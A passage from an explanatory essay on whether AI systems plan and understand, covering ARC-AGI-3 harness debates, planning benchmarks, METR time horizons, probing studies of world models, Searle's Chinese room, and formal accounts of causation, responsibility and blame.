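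ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings available to every customer. The distinction is reasonable because a harness written for one game can contain its author's understanding of that game. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

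TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter, 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. TNW also points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its title overstates the result. The adapter preserves what the model has already worked out, and there is no sign that it supplies the rules of the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that her memory had done the reasoning. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to whether a system can discover rules by acting, while the Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions.

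Newer models have raised both scores. The recent adapter scores below come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, and the recent Standard scores come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
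| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The leaderboard doesn't name the harness for Claude Fable 5.2, but 97.7% can't be its Standard score if Faisal's figure is right.

ARC Prize also found that, while playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote compact descriptions of the game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", along with rules and planned sequences of moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. GPT-6 Astra thus built an explicit model for itself, as Pearl expected machines to do eventually.

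Such models are unusually easy to test in the games because the games are deterministic. Repeating an action in the same state always gives the same result, so one trial can answer a question that would take hundreds of patients in medicine. The systems in ACED have noisy batches, filtered records and a limit of 15 experiments. These differences probably explain much of why the same model could get a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still fail in more than half of the ACED cases.

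### Can language models plan?

Researchers argued about planning for years before these games existed. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes problems about rearranging stacks of blocks with a hand that can hold one block at a time. A program can check whether every step of a proposed plan is possible. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. It solved almost none in a disguised version that gives the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, although the renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

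Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. In his view, they produce text resembling the plans in their training data, without checking whether each action will be possible when the plan reaches it. They also use roughly the same computation for each word, however hard the problem is. He proposed having a model suggest plans and a separate program check them and send back the errors.

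The argument about computation applies less well to models that reason at length before answering, since they can write more when a problem is harder. In 2024, Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps.

"The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, renewed the dispute in June 2025. Reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the solution method. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest versions.

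The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 10 disks without an error about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³) and 15 disks almost never. Accuracy could therefore collapse to zero even if a model has the right method and makes only occasional mistakes. In a rebuttal, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the full list of moves could also exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one.

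That program is in many textbooks, though, so writing it may rely more on memory than on planning. Length doesn't explain all the failures either. One model could complete a Tower of Hanoi that needed 31 moves but not a river crossing that needed 11, possibly because the crossing is rarer in training text.

Later in 2025, Augusto Corrêa and two colleagues found that GPT-5 was about as good as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard planning problems. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but by less than in earlier studies. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but there is still some evidence that they rely too much on familiar words.

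### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer tasks with a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that METR expects an agent to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The agent itself is usually several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

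The horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rates and finds where it crosses 50%. If the agent still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the four-hour tasks, and the only longer ones are 20 tasks of eight hours. A logistic curve through the two success rates, with each doubling of task length counted as one step, gives these estimates:

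| Eight-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 14 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 24 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 113 hours |

Two lucky successes would multiply the horizon by eight. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to write them and time experts on them. METR had already enlarged the collection of tasks in January, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026).

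METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem, so its measure tests finding causes by experiment as well as planning. But most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to study other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. These results are good evidence that agents are improving broadly, but not that they can plan equally well in any domain.

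### Transfer or training

A model may improve at a benchmark because it has become better at learning new things or because its developers trained it on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that this became a problem for the earlier ARC tests, as developers expanded training data to target those tests directly.

Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model can plan in new domains. It quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which ARC Prize credited to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits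 training on that genre of game, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be a better example of transfer. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the improvement extends to tasks nobody explicitly trained it to do. It is still unclear how much practice it had with other robot tasks.

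A comparison between one released model and the next is confounded because the newer model usually differs in many ways at once. A developer could instead take two copies of the same model and give one extra practice on puzzle games and the other the same amount of training on something else. Outsiders would then test both copies on new games and on very different problems that neither had practised, such as repairing a simulated greenhouse or planning a hospital rota whose constraints the model has to discover. If the first copy did better than the second on those problems as well as on the games, it would have learned something more general about how to investigate and plan, whereas an advantage only on the games would mean that the practice had taught it about games.

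Outsiders without access to a model's training could run a weaker version of this test. After the model's release, they could write some tasks that are close to published benchmarks and others that are far from them, and try both sets on a group of people to make them equally difficult. If the model did much worse than people only on the distant tasks, its benchmark scores would probably be due to training on tasks similar to the benchmarks.

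## Is this human-like understanding?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plan its moves accordingly. We would say that a person who did this understood the game, and we might say the same of the model. Whether its understanding is human-like depends on what we expect the model to have in common with a person.

"Human-like" can mean giving the same answers as people, making the same errors, using the same process, or having the same kind of experience. We can often infer little about one of these from evidence about another. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as most adults do, but it doesn't make the common human mistake of answering 54, which is 6 × 9. It also uses binary arithmetic instead of memory, and it presumably has no experience of doing sums.

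### The same answers

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Turing did not claim that passing would logically prove thought. They also explain that fluent answers are weaker evidence of a mind now that people are no longer the only ones who can produce long, varied and appropriate replies. Until recently, it was reasonable to assume a mind behind such replies. They call the habit of seeing a mind in any such text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

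Agreement with people is more informative when a simple rule would give a different answer. Suppose Carla phones a plumber, who fixes a leak. Anton was already dialling another plumber but hung up when he heard Carla talking. Most people would say that Carla's call caused the repair, although Anton's plumber would have fixed the leak if she hadn't called. So a system that only checks whether the repair would have happened anyway will disagree with most people about the actual cause.

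In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) gave ChatGPT 25 puzzles with structures like this one, using letters for the events, and tried other chatbots too. The chatbots picked out the intuitive cause in some cases that philosophers still argue about. The test was small, and many of the puzzles come from a well-known book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Vervoort and Nikolaev set aside the question of whether the chatbots "really" reason.

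For puzzles in Paul and Hall's book, an answer counted as correct if they considered it the intuitive one. By that standard, a system cannot be more correct than people, because people's intuitions define the right answer. Probability problems, by contrast, have mathematically correct answers, which people often get wrong.

### Explaining away

In a simple example, an alarm is a collider because it has two possible triggers, A and B. Each is present half the time, independently of the other. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does.

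There are four equally likely combinations: both triggers, A alone, B alone, and neither. If the alarm rings, we can rule out the last one. A is present in two of the remaining three, so its probability is now 2/3. If we then learn that B is present, only "both" and "B alone" are left, and the probability of A drops to 1/2. B accounts for the alarm, so we have less reason to suspect A, an effect psychologists call explaining away.

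If we learn instead that B is absent, A must have set off the alarm, so A's probability is 1. The difference between these last two probabilities, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, measures the strength of explaining away.

People tend to explain away too little. Many also make a related error, called a Markov violation, by judging that one cause of something is more likely to be present when the other is. Before we know anything about the alarm, A and B are independent, so B's presence should not affect our estimate of A.

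### People and models on the same problems

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 undergraduates at New York University. Both groups answered 11 kinds of question about colliders in stories about the economy, the weather or society, giving each answer as a probability from 0 to 100.

Students and models both judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present, and the correlation between the students' answers and a model's reached about 0.85. But the students explained away very little, with a difference of about 0.1 on the measure above, while most models had much larger differences. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, whereas the students did not. A minority of models made the same error as the students.

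It would be easy to conclude that the models reasoned correctly and the students didn't. But nobody had told them how common the causes were or how reliably they worked, so there was no single right answer. Someone who reasons perfectly may explain away very little, depending on what she assumes. Suppose that each trigger sets off the alarm only 60% of the time, and that something nobody has mentioned, such as a low battery, sets it off 40% of the time. The probability that A is present becomes:

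| What we know | Only A and B matter, and they always work | A and B are unreliable, and other causes exist |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm rang | 67% | 59% |
| The alarm rang and B is absent | 100% | 66% |
| The alarm rang and B is present | 50% | 54% |
| Difference between the last two | 50 points | 11 points |

The students may have reasoned as the right-hand column describes. Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to each set of answers and found that the students allowed more for causes outside the story than most models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed for almost none. The instructions did not specify whether to consider such causes, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference.

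The students' other error is harder to excuse, because the probability of A before the alarm rings is 50% in both columns, whether or not B is present. Their best defence is that the wording may have misled them. In the condensed prompt that Dettki and colleagues print, each cause can "independently bring about" the effect, which a student could accept while still suspecting that the two causes tend to occur together.

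A system can therefore be more correct than people partly because it is less like them. If the models had simply absorbed people's habits from their writing, they should have picked up the errors too, but most didn't. This difference would help in a probability exam but could be dangerous in a clinic. Suppose a doctor is considering two explanations for a fever and a test rules one out. A system that reasons as in the left-hand column would become certain of the other, but the doctor should not, because fevers have many causes.

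The models' good reasoning was also somewhat fragile. Adding irrelevant sentences to the questions reduced explaining away in many of them, although reasoning step by step largely restored it. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, Dettki's (2025) master's thesis, found that replacing the names with random strings did little harm, whereas Yu and Zhou's models lost accuracy when placeholders replaced familiar words. No students answered the versions with random strings or irrelevant sentences, so the comparison can't show whether people would have done better.

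The same short formula describes both the students and the models fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they share an inner process, because different processes can produce results that fit the same formula.

### Reading a representation and changing it

To study the process itself, researchers look inside the network. They often train a simpler program, called a probe, to work out some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that fact, but the network may not use that information to produce its output.

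In Pearl's terms, a successful probe establishes an association. To find out whether a representation drives behaviour, researchers have to intervene by changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

The Othello experiment did both. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million random games of Othello, each recorded only as a list of moves. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, and retrained the network, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been relying on memorised games.

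Their best probe misidentified the contents of a square 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, similar probes got about 26% of squares wrong, while always guessing "empty" would get 47% wrong. A probe can therefore find some information even in an untrained network, so its accuracy means little without this comparison.

Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity until the probe detected a different piece on one square. If the network used its representation of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered board, and they did. Measured against that board, its new list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its original list. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the network can't have memorised what to do, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

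Simpler probes had failed in this study, apparently because the researchers were looking for how the network represented black and white pieces. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead classifies each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A simple probe was enough to detect this distinction between "mine" and "yours". So a network can represent something that people also represent, but organise it in a way they did not expect.

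### A map of Manhattan

The taxi models mentioned earlier are a harder case, because researchers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from one of them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 66% of its journeys were valid. When they replaced 10%, only 6% of its journeys were valid. Another network, trained on random wandering, still completed about half its journeys when they replaced three turns in four.

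Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, as it should, because the streets ahead are the same. The wandering network scored only 0.50 out of 1. The map the researchers reconstructed from its journeys included streets that pointed the wrong way or would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the networks were very far from having learned the real street map.

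Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the wandering network. They could reliably identify the network's current position for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited that position to one next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they edited in random intersections instead. They also found a kind of compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations.

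According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because it loses track of where it is. Training journeys started about 9 moves from the destination, but test journeys typically started 32 moves away. When the network has made many turns and is still far from the destination, its signal for the current intersection weakens and it confuses that intersection with others. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so the turn it chooses can still be legal.

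Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of whether the network treats routes to the same corner alike. The network had represented the correct corner at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came from the difficulty of the whole journey. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout, the share of journeys without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the journeys with detours still failed, so either the network had problems besides losing track of its position or the repair was imperfect.

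The network trained on shortest routes was the best at finding them, but it still had the poorest map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify its position at only 12.7% of intersections. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, which doesn't cover agents that do well only under familiar conditions.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

People who understand something can usually apply it to a new problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a network that had learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. According to Newton, the force is

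F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit them. It found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

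The comparison is somewhat unfair because the comparison model was given the planets' masses, while the network had little chance to learn them from the orbits. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, even though the force on it is proportional to its mass. This could explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain well the formulas that leave out distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

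Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to networks trained on Othello. If such a network uses the board to learn new tasks, it should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position. One network of the type used in language models did this no better than an identical network with no training on Othello (both scored about 0.70 out of 1). Networks that the researchers trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one.

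This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the board representation drives predictions of legal moves. A network may use a representation for one task but make little use of it when learning another. But a person who can see the board could say which player has more pieces without retraining.

These networks are small and learned from a single kind of data, so the results may not apply to large language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 on seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after each set. GPT-4 may still have represented the arrangements, since the wandering network in the taxi case failed the same kind of test even though it represented the right position internally.

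### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's essay "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) contains the best-known argument that no such experiment could show that a program understands. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a set of English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs one.

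The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the instructions and the notes, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can answer that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first might know nothing of what the second understands.

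Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms to connect its symbols to the things they refer to. Searle answered that he would receive the camera signals as more meaningless symbols. Bender and Koller have a similar worry about form and meaning, but they leave open that a system could learn meaning if it had access to more than form. Searle thought that no input could help if the system only follows a program.

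A third objection supposes that the instructions simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. That is true, but simulating a person doing long division does produce the answer. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more like the storm or the division, and the thought experiment doesn't settle that.

Some of Searle's critics also argue that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, so it would be arbitrary to refuse the same evidence from a machine. Searle replied that this confuses how we know that someone understands with what understanding is.

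Searle's argument applies to every program, however it works. An accurate street map inside a network would not have changed his mind, since the network still only follows rules for manipulating symbols. Ned Block's argument, by contrast, depends on how the machine works. He imagined one that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Most people would deny that it was intelligent, even if its replies were perfect. The experiments with Othello and the taxi network are good evidence that those networks do not work this way.

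### Understanding in degrees

Dennett, whose robots illustrated the frame problem, thought Searle's story was misleading because it makes readers picture a man with a few slips of paper, when a program that could really converse in Chinese would be vastly more complicated. He held a functional view of the mind, on which beliefs and understanding are a matter of what a system can do. We take what he called the "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. If this keeps working in many different circumstances, then on his view there is no deeper fact about whether the system has beliefs.

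This gives experiments a clear role, because they can show where the intentional stance fails. On one CLadder question, deleting one unimportant word made GPT-5.2 answer incorrectly. Nobody who treated the model as a reasoner with beliefs about the percentages in the question would have predicted that. The stance works well on other tasks, so a Dennettian could say that the model understands some things and not others, or that its understanding is only partial.

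In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed that there may be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems. Statistical models such as language models would do better where success depends on enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people would do better where data is scarce but causal mechanisms are strong, because they form compact concepts and explanations. This division was sensible at the time but now looks less secure, because GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games very well, and those should favour people.

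*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three levels according to the mechanism behind it. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model has one internal representation for something it encounters in many forms. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, so the feature influenced the model's output as well as correlating with the topic.

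State-of-the-world understanding uses connections between such representations to record facts and track changes, as the wandering taxi network does with its position. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them. Some networks memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to solve new ones, usually as their internal workings become simpler. The orbit network predicted orbits well but seems not to have reached a principled understanding of gravity.

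Beckmann and Queloz think that language models differ from people in how they combine many mechanisms, using crude shortcuts alongside general rules. But people also know 7 × 8 by heart and work out 17 × 24 with a method, so the difference may be one of degree. To show that models and people use the same process, researchers would need comparable measurements from people, which the experiments on Othello, taxis and orbits did not include.

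### Facts and definitions

Suppose two people accept everything Beckmann and colleagues found in the wandering taxi network. One says the network understands the layout of Manhattan because it has an accurate map and uses it. The other says it doesn't, because it has never seen a street and gets lost on long journeys. No experiment would resolve this, because they disagree only about what "understand" means. They may still have good reasons for preferring one meaning. Someone deciding whether to trust the network with a long journey should care about how often it gets lost.

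Other disputes sound similar but are about facts. Many people who doubt that language models understand causes suspect that the models answer from familiar associations. Researchers could test this with the soft drink problem described earlier, in which the drink helps if poor health led people to buy it and harms if the drink caused the poor health. They could look inside the model for a representation of which came first, and reverse it without changing the question's wording. If the model's verdict switched from "helps" to "harms", and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the model would be using the direction of causation to reach its answer. If the verdict stayed the same, the model might be ignoring the direction, or the researchers might have found only something that correlates with it.

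### The same experience

Psychologists distinguish the capacities for planning and self-control that people attribute to a system from the capacity to feel pain, pleasure or anything else. Freire and colleagues note that believing a system can plan and control itself does not commit anyone to believing it can feel. None of the benchmarks or experiments described so far tests whether a system can feel.

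We mostly learn what people feel from what they tell us. A language model's reports are much weaker evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe their feelings, and its developers can train it to claim or deny having any. Its reports are also easy to manipulate. When researchers raised the internal feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge and described its own towers and cables. Normally, when asked about its physical form, it said that it was an AI and had none. That answer is true, but a model could have learned to give it without examining itself.

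Researchers could get better evidence by training a system without any text about consciousness or feelings, a precaution Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed, and seeing whether it brought up the subject itself. That would be difficult, because people refer to their experiences in almost everything they write. A positive result would be hard to explain as imitation, but a negative one would be little evidence against consciousness, since babies and dogs don't discuss it either.

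Theories of consciousness also disagree about where to look for it. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its parts at once. Researchers could look for this in a network with the same methods that revealed the map of Manhattan. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so the same program could be conscious on one machine and not on another, and studying its representations would not reveal which.

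## What causal inference contributes to moral judgment

A machine that feels nothing could still work out that a nurse gave a patient the wrong pill, that she could not have known it was wrong, and that the patient would have died anyway. Each of these findings is at least partly causal and affects how much we should blame her. We may also want to know whether she meant to harm the patient or accepted the harm as a side effect.

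Philosophers commonly hold that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she caused it, according to *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility*. Causing the outcome isn't enough by itself, since we might not hold a person responsible for breaking a window if she had no control over her movements.

### Two riflemen and one death

In the firing squad example from *The Book of Why*, soldiers A and B both shoot the prisoner, and either shot is enough to kill him. Lawyers often use the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of the death only if the prisoner would have lived without it. He would still have died if only one soldier had fired, so by this test neither soldier caused his death.

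In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation that repairs this by applying the but-for test under changed circumstances. A's shot counts as a cause of the death if it meets these conditions:

1. A fired and the prisoner died.
2. There is some contingency under which the death depends on A's shot. Here, the contingency is that B holds his fire.
3. Under that contingency, A's shot still kills the prisoner, even if we hold any of the steps between shot and death at the values they really had.
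4. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "A fired and sneezed" is not a cause.

The same reasoning applies to B, so both shots are causes.

Without condition 3, the definition would count too many events as causes. Suppose A's bullet killed the prisoner and B's arrived a moment later. If A had not fired, the death would have depended on B, so B's shot meets condition 2. But B's bullet killed nobody. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that A doesn't fire, the prisoner survives even though B shoots. B's shot therefore fails condition 3, and only A's is a cause.

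Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed it again, so that we may hold other events at their real values but not at imagined ones. Under this version, when both bullets strike together, the two shots together are the cause, and each shot is only "part of a cause".

His example of two polluters shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

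| Amount that kills the fish | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are both causes | A and B are both causes |
| 80 kg | A is a cause; B is one only if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg | Only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | A and B are both causes | Only A and B together |

In the middle row, under the older definitions, whether B is a cause depends on an amount that A never dumped. Under the newer one, B is not a cause at all, although Halpern notes that B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law. He says he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

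### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition can't express the difference between casting the deciding vote and joining a landslide. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0. For each rifleman, k is 1 because the other would have to hold his fire, so each has a degree of 1/2. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a sixth could change the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

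The six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual model did.

Chockler and Halpern don't offer degree of responsibility as a measure of guilt. If twenty riflemen fire at once and any one shot would kill, each has a degree of only 1/20, but a murderer shouldn't be able to reduce his guilt by recruiting nineteen others. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and say that moral questions seem to need both. President Truman, for example, was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but to decide whether he acted wrongly we also have to consider what else he could have done.

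### What people could have foreseen

Responsibility in this sense depends on what happened, whereas blame also depends on what the person believed. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the person considered possible before acting.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live round and nobody knows which. The man with the live round has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But each of them, before firing, should think there is one chance in ten that his is the live round:

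blame = 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10

If someone had convinced the man with the live round that his rifle held a blank, his blame would be 0, even though he killed the prisoner.

If blame depended only on what a person believed, ignorance would be a perfect excuse, so we sometimes need to judge her by what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. She didn't know about this side effect, so relative to her own beliefs her blame is 0. But if the medical literature documents it well, a lawyer can argue that she should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and relative to those beliefs her blame is high. The formula can be applied to either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which one to use. We would face the same choice in judging a medical program that could have looked up the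 warning but didn't.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives that the earlier definition left out. They start with how much more likely the harm was, given what the person did, than it would have been under an alternative. They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost her more:

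blameworthiness = (increase in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swimmer has a 90% chance of drowning if the lifeguard stays in his chair and a 20% chance if he swims out. Staying in the chair raises the probability of drowning by 0.7. With N = 10, a tiring swim with a cost of 2 gives 0.7 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.56, while a swim among sharks with a cost of 9 gives 0.7 × (10 − 9)/10 = 0.07. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts. How high a cost to assign to swimming among sharks is a moral question, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the reduction for cost is somewhat subjective.

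By contrast, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives rifleman A a blameworthiness of 0 if he is certain that B will fire and hit, because A's own shot then doesn't raise the chance of death. The same is true of B if he is equally certain about A. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result in a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones had been certain of this, his blameworthiness would have been 0, although he meant to kill.

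Two murderers who shoot at the same victim would have a poor defence if each said he had expected the other to hit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's best reply to this objection comes from their discussion of fishermen who together destroy a fish stock, although one boat more or less makes little difference. If we treat the group as a single agent, it could have acted otherwise and saved the fish, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. They leave how to divide that blame among the members for further research.

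According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's summary, Cushman (2008) found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the result when deciding on punishment. If two drivers look at their phones and only one hits a child, people who follow this pattern will consider both equally reckless but give the one who hit the child a harsher punishment. A machine that gives a single "blame score" would not separate these two judgments.

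### Means and side effects

In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. Most people think this is acceptable, because the one person's death is a side effect of saving the five. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intention by fixing an outcome at the value the action would give it and asking whether the agent still has a reason to act. If she doesn't, she was acting to bring about that outcome.

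If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. If the five were safe whatever she did, leaving the lever alone would score 0, which is better than pulling it, so she intended to save the five. If the one man were going to die whatever she did, leaving the lever alone would score −6 and she should still pull it, so she did not intend his death.

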